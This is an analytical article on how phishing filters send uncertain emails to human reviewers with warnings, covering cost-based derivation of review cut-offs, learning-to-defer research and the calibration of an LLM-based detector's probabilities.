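# The grey zone in phishing filters and what it shows about sending uncertain AI decisions to people

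## How phishing filters treat uncertain mail, and where the 60 to 95 percent band comes from

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker poses as a bank, a shop, an employer or another trusted party to get a person's password, card number or money. In a typical phishing email, the attacker says that an account will close within the day and links to a good copy of the bank's login page. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, class phishing as a "semantic attack", one that relies on confusing people. This also makes it hard for software to recognise, because the code of the message can be in order even though the sender is lying.

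Mail services run a filter on incoming mail. It computes a score from features such as the sender's address, the wording and where the links lead. In the simplest case, the score is a probability that the email is phishing. A *false positive* is a genuine email that the filter flags as dangerous, so the recipient may miss an invoice or a job offer and never learn of it. A *false negative* is a phishing email that the filter lets through, and a thief may use it to empty the recipient's bank account.

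Suppose that the filter blocks all mail that scores above a single cut-off. Raising the cut-off releases some mail that the filter used to block and blocks nothing new, so false positives can only fall or stay level, and false negatives can only rise or stay level. Lowering it does the reverse. Suppose also that a company's accountant gets two emails asking for a supplier to be paid into a new bank account, one from the supplier and one from a thief who has copied the supplier's style, and that the filter rates both at 80 percent. A cut-off at 70 blocks both and a cut-off at 90 delivers both, and no other setting can separate them. A better filter that detects some difference between the two messages can reduce both kinds of error. But as long as some genuine emails look more suspicious than some fraudulent ones, whoever sets the cut-off is choosing which mistake to make more often.

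Detection methods differ in the mistakes they tend to make. A blocklist is a list of web addresses already known to be fraudulent. A filter that blocks only listed addresses will almost never block a genuine one, but it will miss every attack newer than the list. Detectors based on machine learning catch attacks that nobody has listed yet, but they also flag more genuine mail. In *David versus Goliath*, a conference paper from April 2024, Greco, Desolda and colleagues conclude that fully automatic filtering suits only methods with a very low chance of false positives, such as blocklists. For uncertain cases, they describe showing the user the email with a warning.

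### Three emails and two cut-offs

The term "grey zone" and its probability range come from *APOLLO* (Desolda, Greco and Viganò, 2024), a paper about a phishing detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Emails in the grey zone, for example those with a 60 to 95 percent probability of being phishing, reach the recipient with a warning, and the recipient makes the final decision.

Three emails illustrate the design. The first claims that a parcel is waiting for a small customs fee. The filter rates it at 99 percent and blocks it, so the recipient never sees it. The second is the request to the accountant about the supplier's new bank account. The filter rates it at 80 percent and delivers it with a warning, and the accountant has to decide whether to trust it. The third is a shop's newsletter with a shortened link, which the filter rates at 30 percent and delivers without a warning.

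Showing no warning is also a decision, though it is easy to overlook. If the percentages are accurate, 30 of every 100 emails with the same rating as the newsletter are phishing, and they look like any other email in the inbox.

The *grey zone*, or band, is the range of scores in which the system hands a case to a person instead of automatically blocking or passing it. In this example, it runs from a *lower cut-off* of 60 percent to an *upper cut-off* of 95 percent. *Deferral* is handing the case over, and the *reviewer* is the person who then decides. The reviewer here is the recipient of the email, but in other examples it is a security analyst or a radiologist.

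With two cut-offs, an operator can set the upper one high, so that few genuine emails are removed, and the lower one low, so that little phishing arrives without a warning. With a single cut-off, improving one of these makes the other worse. The accountant now has to handle that trade-off for the mail between the two cut-offs, without the filter's help. At a rating of 80, one message in five is genuine. If the accountant sorts this mail well, the arrangement beats any single cut-off. If the accountant opens everything, the result is the same as with a single cut-off at 95, and if the accountant deletes everything, it is the same as with one at 60.

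The same arrangement is appealing for other AI systems. A program that reads X-rays, or an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user, could act alone when it is confident and ask a person when it is not. But it is unclear whether the design would carry over to such systems, or whether it works for phishing in the first place. After describing the grey zone, Desolda and colleagues remark that most users understand neither the importance nor the meaning of the warnings, and they give this as the reason phishing still succeeds. If they are right, the filter passes its hardest cases to people who cannot make sense of the warnings attached to them, which may defeat the whole design or only some versions of it.

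### Active and passive warnings

Warnings can be passive or active. A *passive* warning is only displayed, such as a coloured bar above the email or an icon beside the sender's name, and the user can read on without touching it or noticing it. An *active* warning interrupts the user by covering the page or stopping the click, and the user must choose whether to go back or continue.

By 2007 browsers used both active and passive warnings, and Internet Explorer 7 chose between them according to how certain it was. Egelman and colleagues report that when a site was on Microsoft's blocklist of confirmed phishing sites, the browser filled the screen with an active warning that recommended closing the window but offered a way through to the site. When a site looked suspicious but was not on the list, the browser showed a small popup with no recommendation and no choices, which Egelman and colleagues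 count as passive. This differs from the grey zone because users still made the decision even for confirmed sites, and only the strength of the warning changed with certainty.

Desolda and colleagues report that passive warnings are the most common kind in mail programs today and that only web browsers use active ones. The second claim is too strong, because Gmail can show a prompt when a user clicks a link to an untrusted domain, which is an active warning or close to one. According to *Advanced phishing and malware protection*, Google's help page for administrators of Gmail in organisations, the prompt appears for such links in any email when the relevant setting is on, and only for those in suspicious emails when it is off.

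### The origin of the figures

The "60% to 95%" band in Desolda and colleagues' paper on phishing filters is an illustration, not an industry setting. They give the figures in parentheses after an "e.g.", and for the practice itself they cite a 2010 article by Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues, *Teaching Johnny Not to Fall for Phish*. In their draft of that article, Kumaraguru and colleagues argue for automatic filtering backed by warnings and training, but they give no such band.

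The lower limit also differs between *APOLLO* and the April 2024 conference paper, both of which Francesco Greco and Giuseppe Desolda of the University of Bari worked on. In the introduction to the conference paper, Greco and colleagues write that filters leave the choice to the user when the probability of a threat is below a threshold, "e.g., below 95%", and they name no lower limit. A few pages later they give an example range of 70 to 95 percent. For the practice of warning in uncertain cases, they cite a 2019 study of email warnings by Petelka, Zou and Schaub, not Kumaraguru. *APOLLO*, which an ACM journal accepted that October, puts the lower limit at 60 percent. An email rated at 65 percent would therefore carry a warning under *APOLLO*'s range but not under the earlier one, and neither paper gives a reason for its choice.

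A follow-up paper, *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025), gives no figures and refers only to content that a filter classifies as phishing "with low confidence". It cites Kumaraguru again and describes warnings as the solution that most current systems adopt.

The Bari researchers did not build a band into their own tools either. APOLLO asks GPT-4o for a label, phishing or legitimate, and for a probability between 0 and 100 percent, but an email labelled "phishing" triggers a warning whatever its percentage. Greco, Desolda and Esposito (2023) describe an earlier tool in *Explaining Phishing Attacks* that also sorts mail into two classes. They argue that the user must make the final decision because even the best models misclassify some emails, and blocking or deleting important mail harms people's work. Taken strictly, this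 argument extends beyond the grey zone and gives the user the last word on every flagged email, whether its probability is 80 or 99 percent.

The grey-zone design has better support than the 60 and 95 percent cut-offs. A separate research team arrived at the same idea in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long-term study inside a large company. The researchers added warnings to simulated phishing emails, some with a list of reasons for suspicion, such as a mismatch between the sender's address and the displayed name. They suggest that a mail system could generate such lists automatically for suspicious emails "when there is not sufficient certainty to block the email", which describes the grey zone without giving percentages. The figures 60 and 95 are convenient for working through examples, but they are not evidence of where any company has set its own cut-offs.

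### What mail services and browsers do now

The large providers apply different levels of treatment to suspicious mail, but they do not publish percentages, and the level does not always depend on a single score.

In Gmail for organisations, an administrator can choose among three actions for each type of threat: leave the email in the inbox under a warning banner, move it to the spam folder, or quarantine it for an administrator to check. The types include encrypted attachments from untrusted senders, domain names that resemble the company's own, and outside addresses bearing an employee's name. For most threats on Google's list, the default is to leave the email in the inbox with a banner. Google's help page gives no score or cut-off. According to the page, the yellow banner appears only in the web version of Gmail, so people who read their mail in a third-party app receive the email without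 the warning.

Gmail can also handle uncertain mail without involving a person. When the option described in Google's *Help prevent phishing with pre-delivery message scanning* is switched on, Gmail briefly delays a suspicious message and runs further checks before delivering it. The grey zone as Desolda and colleagues describe it omits the possibility that a system can sometimes run more checks before asking a person.

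Microsoft's scheme looks more like a scale of certainty. According to Microsoft's online documentation as of March 2026, its cloud mail service sorts unwanted messages into spam, high confidence spam, phishing, high confidence phishing and bulk mail. By default, the service quarantines both phishing categories, including the less certain one, and they differ in who can release the message afterwards. Cau and colleagues' remark that most systems show low-confidence phishing with a warning therefore fits Google's defaults much better than Microsoft's.

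Microsoft's instructions list four positions on the slider that administrators use to adjust sensitivity to phishing: "Standard", "Aggressive", "More aggressive" and "Most aggressive". In a 2021 thread on the company's forum, *Advanced phishing thresholds in anti-phishing policies in Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, an administrator quotes the official explanation of the "Aggressive" setting, under which the service treats messages it identified as phishing with a "high" degree of confidence as if the degree were "very high". The administrator asks how Microsoft calculates the degree of confidence.

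For spam, the March 2026 documentation does use numbers, tying the verdict "spam" to a spam confidence level of 5 or 6 and "high confidence spam" to levels 7 to 9. These levels are steps on a scale, not probabilities, and they may no longer be cut-offs. Palisade's *Provider deliverability · Microsoft 365 / Exchange Online*, a vendor's guide from September 2026, quotes newer Microsoft documentation, according to which the level determines neither the verdict nor the action, and messages with different verdicts can have the same level.

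The closest match to the two cut-offs is in an older product, Exchange Server, the mail software that a company runs itself. Administrators can set separate spam levels at which the server quarantines, rejects or deletes a message, according to Microsoft's *Exchange spam confidence level (SCL) thresholds*. The customer can see these thresholds, but they apply to spam in general, and none of the three actions shows the recipient the message with a warning.

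Browsers still rely largely on lists to detect phishing. *Cloaking, Detonation, and Client-side Phishing Detection*, a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on the company's Defender security software, explains that Edge checks web addresses with a Microsoft service called SmartScreen, while Chrome and Firefox use Google's Safe Browsing. The service returns the address's reputation, and the browser warns about or blocks known phishing pages. Detection on the user's own device, without a list, would catch newer attacks, but it misses some phishing pages and flags some legitimate ones, and an attacker can download the browser and adjust a fake page until the detector no longer flags it.

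A browser warning of this kind therefore appears for an address that somebody has already identified as bad, and it is almost always right. A warning on emails rated at 80 percent would be wrong one time in five. This difference limits how far browser experiments apply to the grey zone. For the study by Egelman and colleagues, Microsoft added the researchers' fake Amazon and eBay pages to its blocklist, and the researchers altered Firefox's list themselves, so the warnings they set off were all correct. The participants' reactions are evidence of how people respond to true alarms, but people in the grey zone also have to deal with false ones.

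## Where the two cut-offs should lie

The Bari researchers give no reason for placing the cut-offs at 60 and 95 percent. A reason would have to take into account how much harm each of the two kinds of mistake does and how much trouble it is to ask someone. Given these three quantities, we can work out where the cut-offs belong with a little algebra. We can also use the same algebra in reverse, to work out what a person who chose 60 and 95 percent would have to believe about the three quantities.

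### The costs behind 60 and 95 percent

Let A be the harm from blocking a genuine email, B the harm from delivering a phishing email without a warning, and r the cost of one review, all in dollars. A and B are averages, since many phishing emails do no damage at all and a few empty a bank account. Let p be the probability that an email is phishing. Assume that the filter states p accurately, which real filters may not do, and that the reviewer never makes a mistake. The average cost of each option is then:

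- blocking: (1 − p) × A, because blocking does harm only if the email is genuine
- delivering without a warning: p × B, because delivery does harm only if the email is phishing
- review: r, whatever the email turns out to be

Review has a lower expected loss than delivery when r is less than p × B, which means p is above r/B. It has a lower expected loss than blocking when r is less than (1 − p) × A, which means p is below 1 − r/A. The grey zone should therefore run from r/B to 1 − r/A. If phishing becomes more damaging, the lower cut-off falls and the upper one does not change. If r rises so much that r/B exceeds 1 − r/A, there should be no grey zone, and the operator does best with a single cut-off at A/(A + B), where blocking and delivering have the same expected loss.

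A lower cut-off of 60 percent means r = 0.6B, and an upper cut-off of 95 percent means r = 0.05A. Since r is the same in both, 0.05A = 0.6B, so A = 12B. Someone who chooses these cut-offs is in effect saying that losing a genuine email is twelve times as bad as delivering a phishing one.

Spam researchers have accepted much higher ratios. In 2000, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues tested a filter under three ratios of A to B in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*. They used 999 for a filter that deletes blocked mail, since most users would find the loss of a genuine message unacceptable. They used 9 for one that returns the message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, and 1 for the same arrangement if the recipient does not care about the sender's extra work. A later paper, *Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail*, also uses a ratio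 of 1 for mail that the filter only flags as possible spam.

A ratio of twelve seems too high for most companies, though it is only a little above the value for mail that the sender can resend. A missed spam message takes its recipient a second to delete, but a missed phishing email can do far more harm. B is therefore higher for phishing, and if A stays the same, the ratio falls. A quarantine from which someone can release a blocked message lowers A, and the ratio falls further. Twelve is defensible for a filter that deletes the mail it blocks and whose users rarely fall for phishing.

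The implied cost of a review is harder to accept. The equation r = 0.6B means that reviewing one warning costs more than half as much as letting a phishing email through. Suppose that a review takes half a minute of an employee's time at $30 an hour, or 25 cents. Then B is about 42 cents and A is $5. If a successful attack costs $500, a B of 42 cents means that only about one in 1,200 unflagged phishing emails succeeds. If one in 50 succeeds, B is $10, and the lower cut-off should be 2.5 percent instead of 60. The upper cut-off stays at 95 percent, and $5 is not an unreasonable cost for a lost genuine email, so on these figures only the lower cut-off looks wrong.

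The 60 percent could be defended on the grounds that the lost half a minute is not the only harm. With a lower cut-off of 2.5 percent, 39 of every 40 warnings at the bottom of the band would be on genuine mail, and recipients might stop reading warnings altogether. The true r would then include the attacks they overlook later. This argument is fair, but it needs an estimate of the damage, and neither *APOLLO* nor the earlier Bari paper contains one.

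Zhou, Yao and Luo (2014) have already calculated such cut-offs for email from a table of losses. Their filter, described in *Cost-sensitive three-way email spam filtering*, sorts mail into three folders, one of them for suspected spam that the user examines further. They criticise earlier three-way filters for setting the two cut-offs by intuition, and report that their own approach sends fewer genuine messages to the spam folder.

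### Spending a fixed number of reviews

An operator who cannot put a price on a review may still know how many reviews people can handle. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, start from such a limit. Their system also has two cut-offs, and they look for the pair that gives the best results within that limit.

If all mistakes count equally, the two cut-offs should lie the same distance from 50 percent, however the scores are distributed. A system deciding alone blocks an email rated more than 50 percent likely to be phishing and delivers one rated below that. If the rating is p, the system is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A perfect reviewer removes that risk, so a review helps most at 50 percent, where the system would be wrong half the time, and less towards either end. The best use of the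 budget is therefore to review the emails rated nearest 50 percent.

A band from 60 to 95 suits this aim poorly. The recipient would examine an email rated 90, which the filter could block with a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. An email rated 55 would arrive without a warning, although it is more likely to be phishing than not.

Muric and Minton also consider F1, a common score that combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases that the system finds. The best single cut-off for F1 is never above 50 percent, and the most useful band for review can extend further on one side of it than on the other. This puts the band even further from one that starts at 60 percent. In their simulations of 10,000 cases each, they paired 30 lower cut-offs between 1 and 50 percent with 30 upper ones between 50 and 99 percent and ran each pair 100 times, so they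 never tested a lower cut-off of 60 percent.

In the simulations, when most scores lie near 0 or 100 percent, reviewing a fifth of the cases brings F1 to about 0.93 at best, and further reviews add less and less. Muric and Minton also applied the method to their company's software for matching records, where they estimate an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3 percent of the pairs under review. They did not have the correct answers for these pairs, so the estimate depends on the software's probabilities being accurate.

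It also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Muric and Minton say they made this assumption on purpose, to focus on the effects of the cut-offs, the scores and the budget. They leave imperfect reviewers to future work.

Unequal costs can pull the band above 50 percent even with a fixed review budget. A perfect review saves p × B or (1 − p) × A, whichever is smaller. The saving is greatest when p = A/(A + B), which is about 92 percent if A = 12B, and it drops to 0.6B at both 60 and 95 percent. The puzzling review cost from the previous calculation, r = 0.6B, can therefore also reflect a limited number of reviews, since it equals the saving from the least useful review in the budget. Scarcity may explain why r is so high, but the cut-offs still imply that A is twelve times B.

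### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Recipients of phishing warnings are far from perfect reviewers. Let m be the miss rate, the share of phishing emails that the reviewer lets through, and f the wrong-refusal rate, the share of genuine emails that the reviewer refuses. To keep the algebra short, we ignore the time and effort of reviewing and assume that a phishing email that gets past the reviewer does the same average harm B as one that arrives without a warning. The average harm per reviewed email is then p × m × B from misses plus (1 − p) × f × A from wrong refusals.

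The cut-offs are easiest to express as odds, the probability that the email is phishing divided by the probability that it is genuine, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 60 percent gives odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and 95 percent gives odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19.

Review beats delivery if

p × m × B + (1 − p) × f × A < p × B.

Moving the misses to the right-hand side gives (1 − p) × f × A < p × (1 − m) × B, and dividing gives the lower cut-off:

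p/(1 − p) > (A/B) × f/(1 − m).

Review beats blocking if

p × m × B + (1 − p) × f × A < (1 − p) × A,

and the same steps give the upper cut-off:

p/(1 − p) < (A/B) × (1 − f)/m.

There is room between the two cut-offs only if f/(1 − m) is smaller than (1 − f)/m. Multiplying both sides by m(1 − m) gives f × m < 1 − f − m + f × m, which reduces to m + f < 1.

A recipient who opens everything has m = 1 and f = 0. One who deletes everything has m = 0 and f = 1, and one who deletes three flagged emails in ten at random has m = 0.7 and f = 0.3. For all three, m and f add up to 1, and no choice of A and B makes their reviews worth having. The sum drops below 1 only if the recipient deletes phishing more often than genuine mail. Understanding the warning is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting this condition.

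Doctors have used the same formulas since 1980 to decide when to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews this approach, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced. Treating the patient corresponds to blocking the email, and an imperfect test corresponds to the reviewer. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below a "test threshold", and should treat without testing if it is above a "test-treatment threshold", because in either case no test result is strong enough to change the decision.

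The range of probabilities in which a test is worthwhile depends heavily on the stakes. For hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report thresholds based on clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases and on the accuracy of a standard test. Testing makes sense for a stable patient when the probability of tuberculosis is between 8.2 and 97 percent, but for an unstable patient, for whom a delay could be fatal, the range is 0.08 to 23 percent. At a probability of 50 percent, the doctor should test the stable patient but treat the unstable one without testing. If stakes matter this much for mail as well, one pair of cut-offs for everything from newsletters to payment requests is too crude.

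Clinicians' intuitive thresholds also differ from calculated ones. Most physicians say they would not treat tuberculosis at a probability below 20 to 50 percent, while calculations based on the harms of the disease and of the treatment put the threshold at 2 or 3 percent. A reluctance to cause harm by acting, which the simple formula leaves out, may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is a reason to distrust round-number thresholds that nobody has calculated.

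### How good the reviewer has to be

The formulas can also show what kind of reviewer would justify a band from 60 to 95 percent. In odds, the band runs from 1.5 to 19, a factor of 12.7. Dividing the formula for the upper cut-off by the one for the lower removes A/B and leaves

(1 − m)(1 − f)/(m × f) = 12.7.

If a reviewer is equally prone to both errors, then m = f and the left-hand side becomes ((1 − m)/m)². Its square root, (1 − m)/m, must be 3.56, which gives m = 1/4.56, or 22 percent, so the reviewer has to be right about 78 percent of the time. This figure follows from the algebra, and the values of m and f for real recipients have to come from experiments. The matching cost ratio is A/B = 1.5 × 3.56 = 5.3, which is easier to accept than twelve.

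With the ratio held at 5.3 and reviews still free, the band shrinks quickly as the reviewer gets worse:

| Reviewer is right | Lower cut-off | Upper cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of the time | 37 percent | 98 percent |
| 78 percent | 60 percent | 95 percent |
| 70 percent | 70 percent | 93 percent |
| 60 percent | 78 percent | 89 percent |
| 50 percent | no band | no band |

Any cost of reviewing narrows these bands further.

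Of 100 emails rated at 80 percent, like the one about the supplier's new bank account, 80 are phishing and 20 are genuine. If B is $100 and A is $500, delivering them all costs 80 × $100 = $8,000, and blocking them all costs 20 × $500 = $10,000. A reviewer who is right 78 percent of the time misses 17.6 phishing emails and refuses 4.4 genuine ones on average, which costs $1,760 + $2,200 = $3,960. A reviewer who guesses misses 40 and refuses 10 on average, which costs $9,000, so the company would do better to deliver all 100 than to use that reviewer.

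Recipients who make one kind of error much more often than the other can be worth consulting even if their accuracy is below 78 percent. A trusting recipient who misses 60 percent of phishing emails but refuses only 5 percent of genuine ones also justifies the band from 60 to 95, provided that A = 12B. At a rating of 80, this recipient judges only 51 of 100 emails correctly, but the reviews are still worthwhile because they stop 40 percent of the phishing and lose very few genuine emails. A suspicious recipient who misses 5 percent of phishing emails and refuses 60 percent of genuine ones justifies the same band if A is about 2.4B. A single accuracy figure for recipients is therefore not enough to set the cut-offs, and the operator has to know both error rates and the costs.

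Even a skilled reviewer may add nothing, depending on where the costs of mistakes put the decision boundary. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that consulting a person has value only when some possible answer would change which action is best. They illustrate this with a model that reads chest X-rays, five radiologists and five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, the radiologists' answers had some value in all 25 pairs. When a false alarm cost five times as much as a miss, which moves the boundary to 83 percent, they had value in only seven. They also found that in the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the radiologist's answer would have changed nothing 97 percent of the time.

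The radiologists knew just as much whichever way errors were weighted, but few X-rays had scores near 83 percent. A mail filter that gives many emails such scores would benefit more from reviews. But Shah and colleagues let the system weigh the person's answer and choose the action itself, so an unhelpful answer does no damage. In the phishing design, the recipient's choice is final. A review outside the right band therefore makes decisions worse, because the recipient overrules a filter that would have done better alone.

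### Deferring to whoever is more likely to be right

Computer scientists call the basic design classification with a *reject option*. The standard rule, from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, gives every error a cost of 1 and every rejection a fixed cost c. For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states that the system should reject whenever the probability lies between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the system decides alone below 20 and above 80 percent. This is the perfect-reviewer formula with A = B = 1 and r = c, which is why the band is symmetric. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that c has to be low enough, or always making a prediction would cost less.

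Using a fixed cost c for every rejected case assumes that the reviewer does equally well on all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, drop this assumption and call the result *learning to defer*. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on a form without pigment. Under the reject option, the model passes such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising this form, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer is equivalent to the reject option when the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case.

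Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state that if accuracy is the only goal, a system should defer to a person when that person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess.

Suppose the filter rates two of the accountant's emails at 80 percent. One is the request to pay the supplier into a new bank account. The accountant can phone the supplier and would judge such requests correctly 95 times in 100. The other is a notice that a password is about to expire, with a link to a convincing copy of the company's login page. The accountant would judge these notices correctly only 60 times in 100. Under the reject option with c = 0.1, the accountant has to judge both emails, because 80 percent falls between 10 and 90 percent. Under learning to defer, the accountant judges the payment request, because the accountant is more likely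 than the filter to be right about it (95 percent against 80). The filter blocks the password notice, because the accountant is less likely than the filter to be right about that one (60 percent against 80).

The rule can also send a person an email that the filter is nearly certain about. If the filter rates a third email 97 percent likely to be phishing and the accountant would be right 99 times in 100, the accountant should decide. When reviews are free and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a single band for all mail is best only if the reviewer's error rates are the same for every kind of email.

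Mozannar and Sontag tested their approach on small photographs with a simulated reviewer, whose answers they drew from many people's labels. The reviewer was right about 95 percent of the time overall, but 91 percent on cats and 98 percent on horses. Together, the reviewer and a model trained to account for the reviewer's mistakes were right 96.3 percent of the time. An older method, which estimates the model's and the reviewer's confidence separately and picks the higher, reached 95.1 percent, no better than the reviewer alone. The gain from learning where the reviewer errs was small, and email users are not photo labellers.

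An experiment using only AI models shows the danger of ignoring the reviewer's ability. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast model passed its least confident decisions to a slower model that reasons before answering. When a fast model trained for the task deferred to a weaker reasoner, choosing the least confident cases worked better than choosing cases at random, so the fast model's confidence was informative. Even so, the pair was never more accurate than the fast model alone, whatever share of decisions it passed on.

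The more recent *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule by having the system choose both an expert and the extra information to give that expert, so as to minimise the expected loss plus the fees for both. An expert who does badly unaided can become the best choice if the information prevents enough mistakes to justify its fee. A phishing filter would then decide what the warning should say as part of deciding whether to defer. The accountant's 60 percent on the password notice might rise above 80 if the warning named the site behind the link, and the filter should then ask the accountant after all.

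A mail service could apply much of this without building a new filter. Madras and colleagues describe a version in which the designer fits two thresholds to an existing model's scores, taking into account how well people judge the deferred cases. A company that sends its staff simulated phishing could use their reactions to estimate m and f separately for payment requests, login notices and other kinds of mail, and give each kind its own band. The test would also need to include flagged genuine emails, since simulated attacks alone can only be used to estimate m.

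This is limited by what the filter cannot see. The accountant may know that the supplier mentioned a change of bank on the phone last week. That knowledge is the best reason to ask the accountant, but it appears nowhere in the email. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the component that assigns each decision to the system or the person must be accurate enough to identify the cases in which each is better. It can learn that accountants usually judge payment requests well, but not that this accountant got a phone call about this request. When the person relies on such hidden information, the component will probably keep making some errors that no amount of training data can remove.

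## Whether the filter's percentage can be trusted

The cut-off formulas treat the filter's percentage as the true chance that an email is phishing. If an email rated at 80 percent really has a 4 percent chance, nearly all the warnings that the accountant sees at that rating are false alarms, and the formulas put the band in the wrong place.

### Calibration and log-loss

A filter is *calibrated* if, at every rating, the percentage it gives matches the share of emails that are phishing. For example, 80 percent of the emails it rates at 80 percent should be phishing. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*. A tester groups emails with similar ratings, finds the gap between the average rating and the actual share of phishing in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a filter rates 100 emails at 90 percent, of which 70 are phishing,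 and another 100 at 10 percent, of which 10 are phishing. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the error is 0.10.

A calibrated filter can still be useless. If half of all mail is phishing and the filter rates every email at 50 percent, its calibration error is zero, but its ratings can't distinguish phishing from genuine mail. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models that attach one constant confidence to all their answers. A filter also has to rank phishing above genuine mail. The standard measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a random phishing email scores higher than a random genuine one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

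*Log-loss* reflects both calibration and ranking. For each email, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the filter gave to the correct label, and a filter's score is the average over all emails. Lower is better. A filter that rates every email at 50 percent always scores 0.693. An email rated at 80 percent scores 0.223 if it is phishing and 1.609 if it is genuine, so if 80 in 100 such emails are phishing, the average is 0.500. If another filter rates the same 100 emails at 99 percent, it scores 0.010 on each phishing email and 4.605 on each genuine one, for an average of 0.929. Both filters would call all 100 emails phishing and be right equally often, but the overconfident one has a worse log-loss than a filter that rates every email at 50 percent.

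Calibration also depends on which emails the tester groups together, as Nalisnick and colleagues emphasise in their definition. Suppose half the emails rated at 80 percent are payment requests, 95 percent of which are phishing, and the other half are newsletters, 65 percent of which are phishing. The rating is calibrated for the two kinds combined but wrong for each separately. For an accountant who mostly gets payment requests, it understates the risk.

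### APOLLO's labels and percentages

The 2024 test of APOLLO used a model that newer ones have long overtaken. The test is still worth studying because the model gave a label and a percentage in the same answer, and the two diverged.

Desolda and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 4,000 emails from three public collections, half of them phishing and most of them more than ten years old. APOLLO can also look up a link with VirusTotal, a service that gathers verdicts from dozens of security scanners. Scanners now recognise most of these old links, so the researchers made up the scanner counts to imitate better and worse information:

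| Link data in the prompt | Accuracy | Log-loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 percent | 0.113 | 0.994 |
| No scanner has a verdict | 94.9 percent | 0.279 | 0.981 |
| Mildly informative (condition Q25) | 99.9 percent | 0.804 | 0.962 |
| Strongly informative | 99.9 percent | 0.136 | 0.997 |
| Mildly misleading | 44.9 percent | 1.663 | 0.356 |
| Strongly misleading | 45.0 percent | 15.230 | 0.027 |

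In condition Q25, six scanners flagged each phishing link and 22 cleared each genuine one. The model mislabelled four of the 4,000 emails, down from 104 without link data. But its log-loss was seven times as high, and worse than if it had given every email a 50 percent chance of being phishing.

Some emails labelled "phishing" must have had lower percentages than some labelled "legitimate". Only four labels were wrong, so if any cut-off on the percentage had reproduced the labels, the AUC would have been at least 0.998. It was 0.962, which means the percentages did not merely run too high or too low.

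Any explanation for this is conjecture. The model may have based its label on whether any scanner flagged the link and its percentage on how many did. That would fit the recovery in log-loss when 25 scanners flagged each phishing link. The model may also have sometimes given its confidence in the label instead of the probability of phishing, which the prompt asked for.

Whatever the cause, a grey zone based on the percentage would have wasted nearly perfect labels. A phishing email that the model labelled correctly but rated at 20 percent would have reached the accountant without a warning. APOLLO avoids this failure because its warnings depend only on the label. Desolda and colleagues also suggest using an email's log-loss to decide whether to tell the user that the prediction is uncertain, but this cannot work on incoming mail because computing log-loss requires knowing whether the email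 is phishing.

The percentages were also less stable than the labels. The researchers repeated the test without link data five times, with the model's randomness set close to zero. The number of correct labels ranged from 3,890 to 3,909, with no significant difference between runs, but one run produced significantly lower percentages than the others. An email close to a cut-off could therefore get a warning on one run and not on the next.

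Misleading link data did far more damage. When six scanners wrongly flagged each genuine link and 22 wrongly cleared each phishing link, the model labelled practically every genuine email as phishing. Making the scanners agree more hardly changed accuracy but raised log-loss to 15.23. That is possible only if the model wrongly rated a great many phishing emails at or near 0 percent or genuine emails at or near 100 percent. A grey zone cannot catch these errors because the ratings fall outside it.

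Desolda and colleagues consider misleading data rare, given the quality of VirusTotal. Missing verdicts are more of a concern, since a new attack has none at first. When the link data contained no verdicts, the model missed about 198 of the 2,000 phishing emails, compared with about 30 when the prompt left out the link data.

### The share of phishing in the mail

Half of APOLLO's test emails were phishing, but real mail contains much less. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that sells email security, found that 5.6 percent of the emails it analysed in 2025 were malicious. The share is even lower after a blocklist has removed the known attacks.

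Suppose a filter is perfectly calibrated on 20,000 test emails, half of them phishing, and rates 1,000 of them at 95 percent. Of those 1,000, 950 are phishing and 50 are genuine, so 9.5 percent of the phishing emails in the test and 0.5 percent of the genuine ones get this rating. A company then installs the filter, and 1 in 100 of its emails is phishing. Of every 10,000 emails, 100 are phishing and 9,900 are genuine, so on average 9.5 phishing emails and 49.5 genuine ones are rated at 95 percent. About 16 percent of the emails with that rating (9.5/59) are phishing.

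The same result is faster to calculate with odds. A rating of 95 percent is odds of 19 to 1. Moving from mail that is half phishing to mail that is 1 in 100 phishing divides the odds by 99, which gives 0.19 to 1, or 16 percent. By the same calculation, a rating of 60 percent falls to about 1.5 percent.

| Rating, calibrated on half-phishing mail | True chance if 5.6 percent of mail is phishing | True chance if 1 percent is |
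|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 8 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 80 percent | 19 percent | 4 percent |
| 95 percent | 53 percent | 16 percent |
| 99 percent | 85 percent | 50 percent |

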